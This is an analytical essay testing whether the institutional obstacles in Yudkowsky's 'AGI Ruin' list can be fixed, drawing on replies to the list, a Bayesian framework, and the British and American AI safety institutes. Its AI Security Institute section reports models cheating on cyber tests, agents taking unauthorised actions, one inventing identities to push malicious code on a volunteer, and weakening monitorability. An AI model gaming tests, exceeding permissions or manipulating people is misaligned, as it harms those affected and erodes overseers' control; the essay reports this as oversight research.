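# Institutional changes since 2022 as evidence on whether the sociological obstacles to AI safety can be fixed

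## What the list of lethalities says about institutions, and how to test it

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, a web forum he had started. Yudkowsky is an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The essay gives 43 numbered reasons, called lethalities here, to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone on Earth. AGI is AI that can do the whole range of human mental work at least as well as people can. Most of the lethalities concern alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its builders intend. Eleven, called the sociological lethalities here, concern people. They describe companies that cannot all hold back, a research field that makes no progress, and a world without a plan.

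Since then, governments have founded institutes to examine AI models, developers have published safety policies, the European Union and several American states have passed laws, and heads of government have met at summits. Companies have also dissolved safety teams and withdrawn promises. Arguments about superhuman machines are hard to check before such machines exist, but Yudkowsky's claims about institutions can be checked against evidence now, because companies, governments and research fields act every year and leave records.

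### The eleven items

Four of the items (4, 5, 7 and 26) are about restraint among rivals. In item 4 Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot simply "decide not to build AGI", because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. His rough estimate is that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. His example of an unwilling participant is Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, whose leaders he counts among people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". Economists would call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each loses by holding back alone.

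In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer could build only weak, harmless systems and "declare victory", but somebody else would then build the strong one. Item 7 depends on his notion of a pivotal act, a single deed large enough to prevent every other developer from building a lethal AGI. His usual example is burning all the world's graphics chips, which he says he does not advocate. He argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform such a deed. Part of his reasoning is political. If people could stop the other developers without a powerful AI, they could do it today, but they cannot, because the other developers are about as strong as they are and do not want to stop.

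Item 26 is among the technical items, in a passage on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. It describes a hypothetical case in which this research succeeds, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discovers that one of its models is planning to kill people. DeepMind refuses to run the model, but two years later Facebook AI Research builds and runs a similar system, and humanity still dies, only "with more dignity". On this view, knowing about a danger is of little use if only the party that knows holds back.

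Items 37 to 41 are about the quality of the safety field. In item 37, Yudkowsky describes how bright young people attack a hard problem, ignore the veterans, fail, and become veterans themselves. His historical example is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. With AGI, he argues, the first large failure would leave no survivors to become veterans. In item 38, the harshest, he writes that the field "is not making real progress" and could not recognise progress if some occurred. He attributes this to people picking problems on which they can appear to succeed, publishing, and getting funding for more of the same. He therefore expects that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

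The remaining three items in this group are about talent. Yudkowsky does not know how to train others to notice lethal difficulties unprompted (item 39). He argues that paying proven geniuses from other fields "$5 million apiece" would not produce good alignment work, because they made their names where results come back quickly and clearly, and because the funders could not tell good work from bad (item 40). He has slightly more hope for large prizes paid afterwards for good work. He also argues that reading his list does not make anyone a core researcher. That requires the ability to write the list without having seen it, which he says nobody else had done (item 41).

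The last two items are about planning and responsibility. According to item 42, "There's no plan," and a world that was going to survive would have had one decades ago, in writing and in public. According to item 43, the present situation is "not what a surviving world looks like", and in a better world the people in charge would look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics, and half the physicists who went into string theory would have gone into alignment.

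Institutional changes are better evidence on some of the eleven items than on others. No law or new agency could show whether Yudkowsky's own knack for spotting danger can be taught, so the record since 2022 will provide little evidence on items 39 and 41. Items 5, 7 and 26 rely on item 4 and are much weaker if rivals can restrain each other. Events bear most on items 4, 38, 42 and 43.

Two of these items limit what counts as evidence of progress. Under item 38, more money and more researchers, which the field has since gained, are not evidence of progress by themselves. Under item 42, few organisations even realise that they ought to produce "a pretend plan" for appearances, so someone who accepts the list will not be impressed by a published plan unless it stops somebody from doing something profitable.

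### Late rather than impossible

Yudkowsky argues in the list that people are not on course to build a safe superintelligence in time, on the first attempt that matters. Readers often take the list as a proof that survival is impossible, but he writes in the preamble that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He supposes that people could build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that they could find the methods themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. He also doesn't ask for perfection, and would accept a powerful AGI that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

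He makes the point mainly about engineering, but he extends it to the whole list. Refuting the items about institutions therefore requires showing that governments can act soon enough, not just that they can act.

In item 4, Yudkowsky also writes, though summaries tend to omit it, that if all the powerful developers held back together, this "just delays this time limit". The limit goes away only if progress in both computer hardware and software halts across the whole Earth. Otherwise, increasingly weak actors with a shrinking share of the world's computing power become able to build the dangerous system. A pause among the three or four leading companies would be a remarkable political achievement, but it would not remove the time limit. It would give alignment researchers more years, but the critical attempt would still allow no second try. Yudkowsky thinks that either constraint alone,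 a deadline with free retries or a single try with unlimited time, would threaten humanity severely by historical standards.

There are therefore three possible answers to whether institutions can fix the sociological lethalities. The failures may be correctable in time, meaning that ordinary political or organisational effort removes them before the critical systems arrive. They may be correctable too slowly, so that the right laws and habits come some years after they could have helped. Or they may be entrenched, returning after each attempt to remove them because the incentives behind them remain. Slow correction calls for more effort or more time, but more effort of the same kind is wasted on an entrenched failure, where somebody would have to change the incentives.

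### The first replies

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, replied within the month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He conceded more on institutions than on technology. He thought there was a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way" even if there were a consensus about the danger. Not building powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that had often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of meeting such a challenge, but the COVID pandemic lowered his estimate. He also agreed with much of item 38. He thought that many projects meant to help with alignment did not address the key difficulties, because researchers drift towards whatever is tractable, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a great deal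 of revision.

Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He argued that researchers can study toy versions of the failures, and that they have standards for interpretability that they know they do not yet meet. But nothing forces AI companies to solve alignment, because they can sell valuable products without doing so, whereas a bridge builder whose bridges fall down has to find out why before anyone will buy another. Christiano concluded that this "makes the institutional problem vastly harder" but changes the scientific problem much less.

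If Christiano is right, companies and governments, like engineers, can learn from each warning or minor disaster in the years before the critical try, and outsiders can see whether they do. Christiano was also less dismissive of ordinary politics than Yudkowsky. He wrote that strict limits on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate. He thought it strange to prefer a plan in which one laboratory seizes overwhelming power, since states would correctly see that as a threat to their existence.

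In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which gives eight team members' anonymous ratings and comments on the list's 43 items. Items 39 and 42 were among the four that drew the most disagreement. The institutional items that divided the team were 4, 5, 7, 38, 41 and 43.

The comments are more useful than the ratings. On item 4, one respondent thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult but cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible, and perhaps enough to end the acute danger or at least buy time. Another observed that "extreme things can happen in global politics" when circumstances are extreme enough. A third, who mostly disagreed with the item, thought the culture around AI could shift. On item 5, someone agreed with Yudkowsky only on the assumption that item 4 holds, which is the dependence noted above. On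 item 37, a respondent pointed to drug regulators as a sign that humanity is rather cautious about new risks. On item 26, a team member who mostly agreed with the item argued that proof of murderous plans in an existing prototype would dramatically change the conversation among researchers, companies and governments, whereas Yudkowsky expects the rival to carry on regardless.

The strong disagreement with item 42 is less encouraging than it looks. One objector wrote that either there is a plan or "many surviving worlds don't have a plan". The second option doesn't dispute Yudkowsky's claim that there is no plan, only that it matters. The objection to item 39, that no existing research field requires each newcomer to invent all the arguments afresh, is of the same type. Krakovna acknowledged that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much risk followed from it, and a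 single score could not show both. Some of the eight respondents also rated one-line summaries, while others rated the original text. The sample was small, and Krakovna put DeepMind's two alignment teams at roughly 20 to 25 full-time staff, excluding those in strategy and governance. All eight respondents worked for DeepMind, one of the rivals whose restraint was in question.

One exchange in the comments is better evidence about that restraint than any rating. A reader asked whether the safety team could block a project, and Krakovna replied that it could only recommend and give input. She then described the problem in item 4 at the scale of a single company. She did not think complete binding power was possible anyway, because the people who wanted to run the project "could in principle leave and start their own org".

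### Second thoughts

Krakovna later commented on her post that she felt "somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year ago", because of the year's progress in governance and the broad recognition of the risks. She wrote the comment for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2022, which opened for reviews on 22 December 2023 and announced its results on 2 February 2024, so she was referring to the events of 2023. The comment is one person's impression, as she had not repeated the poll. She guessed that her colleagues' views were much the same or had moved a little further from Yudkowsky's.

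MIRI, which published the list, later released an edition with a new opening that describes the lethal danger of AGI as "a fairly commonly accepted view" and cites a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of scientists. This concession counts somewhat against item 43. But MIRI also writes there that many of the particular reasons for the danger are still not widely understood, even among researchers who raise the alarm, and items 4 and 5 are almost unchanged. By MIRI's account, then, people have become worried but are no more able to restrain each other.

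In April 2026 a pseudonymous LessWrong user reviewed all 43 items and judged item 4 "probably wrong", partly because Yudkowsky himself now supports an international treaty against building superintelligence. The reviewer also argues that the resources needed to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) have grown exponentially since 2022, and that making and running such models takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewer estimates that governments serious about blocking development could do so for more than two years, even if algorithms kept improving.

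This is a good answer to half of item 4. Governments can regulate a supply chain with few producers and enormous factories more easily than chips anyone could buy, which is what it was natural in 2022 to think AGI might soon run on. But a commenter replied that the item's full text already allows for delay and rules out only a lasting one, and more than two years is still a delay. The reviewer also assumed that governments would be serious, but the sociological lethalities are about whether they will be. The argument moves the obstacle from physical possibility to political will, and this matters because people can in principle change political will.

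The same reviewer gave no verdict on Section C, which contains items 37 to 43, saying that someone outside the field has no experience with which to dispute it. Another reader had already judged the section in a review posted under *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong. This reader claimed more professional competence on Section C than on the rest of the list and found that it "predicted trends that ended up continuing even today", but gave little detail in support. So the institutional half of the list has had much less scrutiny than the technical half, and most of what it has had is impressions.

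### Four questions for each case

We need to ask the same questions about every case if we want more than impressions. The four questions below were written for this comparison and do not come from Yudkowsky or his critics.

1. Which item on the list would the change correct?
2. Did it alter a decision?
3. Did it survive competition, or a change of government?
4. What did undoing it cost?

Asking about specific items excludes good news that is irrelevant to them. A rule that makes companies label synthetic images may be excellent, but it doesn't address any of the eleven items. Asking about items also prevents a success on one from counting as a success on all of them. A thriving research field would be evidence against item 38 but wouldn't change the case for item 4.

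A decision here means something that a developer or a government would otherwise have done differently, such as releasing a model on a given day, starting a training run or selling to a certain customer. One example is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its public release. If the examiners find a serious flaw, the testing alters a decision when the company fixes the flaw or delays the release. If the company releases the model as planned, the examiners have produced knowledge without restraining the company, which is the situation in item 26. Because companies seldom announce what they chose not to do, altered decisions are often hard to see from outside, and a lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it looks.

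Survival matters because an entrenched failure, by definition, comes back. A promise to hold a model back is easy to keep as long as no rival is close, and an agency is safe as long as the government that founded it stays in office. We learn whether the incentives have changed only when a competitor catches up or the other party wins. Many arrangements from these years have not yet faced such pressure, so they should be recorded as "untested" rather than as successes.

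How hard an arrangement is to undo shows whether it constrained anyone or merely described what people were already doing. A company can rewrite a policy on its website in an afternoon, while repealing a statute takes votes and usually a public fight. If the people who removed a safeguard lost staff, money or an election over it, the safeguard still had some force. The same reasoning applies when an arrangement is created, because a step that requires giving up money, time, power or competitive position is hard to fake. A government that only wants to look concerned is more likely to hold a conference than to give up tax revenue or quarrel with its largest companies.

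None of the four questions measures speed, so each case also needs dates that show how long it took to get from the warning to the rule, and from the rule to its first use. Speed matters because AI developers release new models every few months.

### How much one event should count

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of event matters more than the number of events. Suppose a reader starts out at 50% that the institutional failures are correctable, whether quickly or slowly, and 50% that they are entrenched. A government then founds an AI safety institute. If the failures are correctable, this is very likely, say 90%. If they are entrenched, it is still likely, say 70%, because an institute is cheap and makes a good announcement.

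Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the event if that hypothesis is true. The correctable hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the entrenched one 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Dividing 0.45 by the total, 0.80, gives the reader a new probability of 56% that the failures are correctable. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, each starting again from 50%.

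| Event (all figures invented) | Probability if correctable | Probability if entrenched | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government founds an institute | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A government or company takes a costly action | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| A company drops a promise under competition | 30% | 60% | 33% |

The founding is the most likely of the three events and changes the reader's estimate least, because it was likely under both hypotheses. A costly action is uncommon under either, but it changes the estimate more because it is four times as likely under one as under the other. The resulting estimate also depends on the starting point. Someone nearer to Yudkowsky's outlook, who begins at 10%, would reach only 31% after the same costly action, and could still reasonably expect the worst despite having learned just as much from it.

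The table has two hypotheses, but there were three answers: institutions correct themselves in time, they correct themselves too slowly, or their failures are entrenched. The first two can be separated by splitting the 50% for correctable failures into 25% each. Suppose the costly action comes within a year of the warning that prompted it, and that this has a probability of 60% if institutions correct themselves in time, 20% if they do so too slowly, and 10% if the failures are entrenched. The probabilities of the three answers then become 60%, 20% and 20%. The total for correctable failures is 80%, as before, but most of it is now for correction in time. If the action had been equally likely under quick and slow correction, each would have ended at 40%, and the reader would have learned nothing about whether correction will come in time.

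The rule can be applied to each event since 2022 in turn only if the events are independent, meaning that once one knows which hypothesis is true, one event makes the next no more or less likely. If ten foundings of institutes were independent, multiplying their odds from the table would move the reader from 50% to 93%. But if all ten governments acted because they had attended the same summit and did not want to be left out, the other nine foundings were almost certain after the first, whichever hypothesis was true. Those nine add almost no evidence, so the reader should stay close to 56%.

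The same applies to bad news. If three companies each drop a promise and the reader counts these as separate events, the probability that the world is correctable falls from 50% to 11%. Suppose instead that the second and third companies acted because the first had, and that each was 80% likely to follow in a correctable world and 90% likely in an entrenched one. The probability then falls to 28%, not far below the 33% that a single broken promise gives. Most events in AI policy are linked like this, since companies watch each other and governments copy each other's institutes and statutes. A long list of new institutions, or of broken promises, may contain only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

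## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain was the first country to set up a state body to examine advanced AI models, and it did so in about seven months. In April 2023 the government created a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies.

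The institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It reports having £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and also advises the prime minister on AI. The government's total backing had reached £360 million by May 2026, while the American counterpart was to receive about $10 million that year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

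In its first year, the institute published results for four language models and ran several tests before release. After two years, it had tested more than 30 advanced models by its own count.

### The change of name

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created the institute, and his party lost power to Labour in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the department in charge said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described this as a general retreat from work on the risks of AI in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

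The institute's later work doesn't support that reading. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change", and he wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still studies whether models behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they might manipulate people. None of the eleven sociological lethalities concerns bias, so the institute lost little that matters here. It has also outlasted a second prime minister, Keir Starmer, whose Labour colleague Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026.

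### A test before release, step by step

The institute first needs access to the model, which the major developers give it before release under voluntary agreements. The depth of access matters as much as the date, because a tester who sees only what a customer sees will miss a good deal. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with providing tools and details of safeguards that the public never gets.

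The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post from October 2024, describes what happens next. Staff pick models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power spent on training as a rough guide. They then test in four areas:

- misuse, above all help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- effects on people and society, such as manipulation
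- the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human help
- the strength of the model's safeguards

Some tests are sets of questions, and another language model marks the answers using experts' grading rules. Others give the model tools and a task, such as finding text hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. The most laborious method is a trial that compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Staff judge the results by comparing the model with humans or earlier models.

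Developers leave little time before a release, so the institute was piloting three tiers, in which worrying results at one level trigger the next.

| Tier | Methods | When it applies | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tailored efforts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | When tier 1 suggests a relevant jump in ability | 1–2 weeks |
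| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes trials with human participants | After a large jump, or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

The institute gives its findings to the model's developer and also works with Britain's national security agencies, but the public sees much less. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* appeared, the institute had evaluated 22 unnamed models but published only two detailed evaluations.

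The developer then decides whether to repair the flaw, release the model anyway, or wait. The institute does not certify models as safe, because its staff think the science is too young. In 2024 they hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold and should trigger action. In November 2026 a committee of MPs still listed the lack of risk thresholds among the gaps in British safeguards.

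### What the findings changed

The institute's best-documented effects are repairs to safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that his team breaks through a model's protections and tells the company, which then tries to fix the problem and reports back. In the spring of 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests.

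These are altered decisions, so the institute passes the second of the four questions, but only partly. A company that fixes such a flaw gets expert labour from the British state and a product that is harder to abuse, and gives up very little. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what the institute found. The fixes haven't solved the problem either, since the institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested. Some delays may have gone unannounced, but both the institute and the developer would have had reason to publicise a clear case.

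The institute's findings have had a more visible effect on the government itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement. On 15 April two ministers warned businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require attackers with rare skill. In November the institute briefed Burnham on the prospect of AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He had the briefing published and told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

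This matters for Yudkowsky's item 26, in which one laboratory discovers a danger and knowing about it does no good. People outside the company learned about Mythos within days and told others to prepare, but that was all they had the power to do.

### Limits the institute found in its own tests

In July 2026 the institute warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate how dangerous a model is. An AI agent with a larger budget can work for longer and try more approaches, so a low-budget test may stop before the model succeeds. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests could make wrong decisions about risk, including whether to release a model.

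The warning also applies to the three tiers, which depend on quick automated tests to show when a model needs slower and more expensive ones. If the quick tests miss a jump in ability, the institute may never run the others. The institute had listed this as an open question in 2024. More money would help, and the government has provided some, but it would not give the institute more time to test a model before release.

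The same month, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability. It also had given agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed and the institute identified no real-world harm, but it had not fully contained the systems it was testing.

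The December finding is more worrying in the long run. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that let people notice when an AI agent does something undesirable. Many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it published a warning on the subject in May. So models have become harder to oversee even though there are more examiners with better funding.

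### Access in 2026

For most of the institute's history, its critics could only warn that a developer might refuse it a model. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Three weeks later Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan replied with a general account of how Britain could gain leverage over its suppliers.

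The first refusal the institute confirmed came in September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on the first of the month and did not give it to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had been absent from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic explained that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

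Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first.

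The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Narayan announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and attributed this to conversations with the Americans. He added that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome was. It is unclear how much the institute missed. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

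The episode shows that the institute needs the consent of the companies' government as well as that of the companies. Good relations with Anthropic's staff are of limited use if the White House tells Anthropic to wait.

### The missing law

Neither the institute nor any other body in Britain can demand access to a model or stop its release. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* stated that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks, and that the institute "has no statutory power". Existing laws mostly apply once somebody uses a system, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers.

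Labour had promised to change this. Its 2024 manifesto offered "binding regulation" for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but no bill appeared under Starmer. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham either. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it lacked the government's support, and such bills rarely become law without it.

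Ministers kept legislation as an option and sometimes used it as a threat. Narayan told MPs in July that it might eventually form part of the government's approach. In September, officials told developers that Britain expected full visibility of new models and might legislate to get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The Joint Committee, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and a single regulator to enforce them. In November, after its inquiry into AI, the Commons committee on business and science asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wanted a regulator with legal powers to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons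 Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence. The separation seems sensible. Developers show the institute their weaknesses partly because it has no power to punish them, and they might show less to a body that did.

The government replied to the Joint Committee on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He wants the G20 countries to agree on such principles, which he calls a Manchester Compact, in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had set no timetable for a bill of its own. Developers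 therefore had less reason to worry about the threat of legislation in December than in September.

### How much the institute corrects

The institute's record gives more reason for optimism than its founding alone. Governments that only wanted to look concerned would have been less likely to fund it for three years, under three prime ministers and two parties. The institute also attracted capable people for less than companies pay, and within a year it was testing models before release. Somebody in authority was therefore looking for flaws, which Yudkowsky says in item 43 would happen in a surviving world.

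The government has so far avoided politically difficult steps, such as passing a law that its largest technology suppliers dislike or quarrelling openly with Washington. The institute's survival has also been easier because neither party wanted to close it. No statute protects it, so a government that did want to close it could presumably do so without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

The institute's limited reach is another difficulty. It estimated in July that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if the leading companies cooperated perfectly, others would therefore have similar abilities in this area after only a short delay. This is Yudkowsky's item 4 on a smaller scale and a faster schedule. Once a developer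 has published such a model, neither the institute nor a new regulator could recall every copy.

A British law would help with companies that want to sell in Britain. It would probably not have obtained Mythos 5.1 in September, since Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone outside the United States. The lack of a law may also be more than a delay. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, argued in September that Britain's special access to American models was partly why its government would want to stay in step with Washington. If Jones is right, the more valuable the access becomes, the more the government risks by legislating against the companies that grant it. A separate regulator might ease this conflict but would not remove it.

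Britain could examine models within months, but after more than two years it still cannot stop one. If Burnham keeps to his order of events, a bill would have to wait until the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after Labour's promise. He acknowledged to the committee that the technology might require governments to start introducing safeguards before then.

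## The American institute and the federal government's changes of course

The United States founded an institute in the same autumn as Britain. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of this order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

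The institute therefore needed developers' consent from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements on research and testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) puts the institute's first budget at $10 million and reports that it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

### A new president and a new name

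Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, within days of returning to office, according to an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). This ended the duty to share test results. Trump could revoke the order on his own because Congress had never written its contents into law.

The institute had no more legal protection than the order did, but Trump kept it. The administration left it out of that winter's AI summit in Paris, and in late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were about to rename it. A draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. Within days the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In the announcement he complained of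 "censorship and regulations", according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that he wanted a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, but that he added "we're not going to regulate it".

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the core mission, which both parties supported. That is mostly right about the testing, but the mission did change. The centre's staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess Chinese and other foreign systems. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they also represent American interests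 abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October CAISI had taken its third name, CAISSI.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

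CAISI had also renegotiated the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, under the previous administration, to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Forty evaluations is a respectable number for a small office, but there is little public evidence of what they changed. Transformer looked at the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's findings may be classified, so this comparison could be unfair to it.

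### What became of clearance before release

The White House had spent 2025 removing rules that might slow AI companies down, and had also begun trying to override state AI laws. It changed course because of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed British ministers in April. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials, who were worried about misuse of such systems. On 4 May, the day before CAISI's announcement, news reports said the administration was considering pre-clearance, under which a new model would need government approval before its release.

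Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an order that month but postponed it because of concerns about regulation. He signed a milder one on 2 June. The final order gave the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

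Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. They are to consult the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, the one federal office with two years' practice at testing models for their developers.

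Pre-clearance had therefore been formally ruled out, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a harsher restriction. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown called this an unprecedented use of export controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

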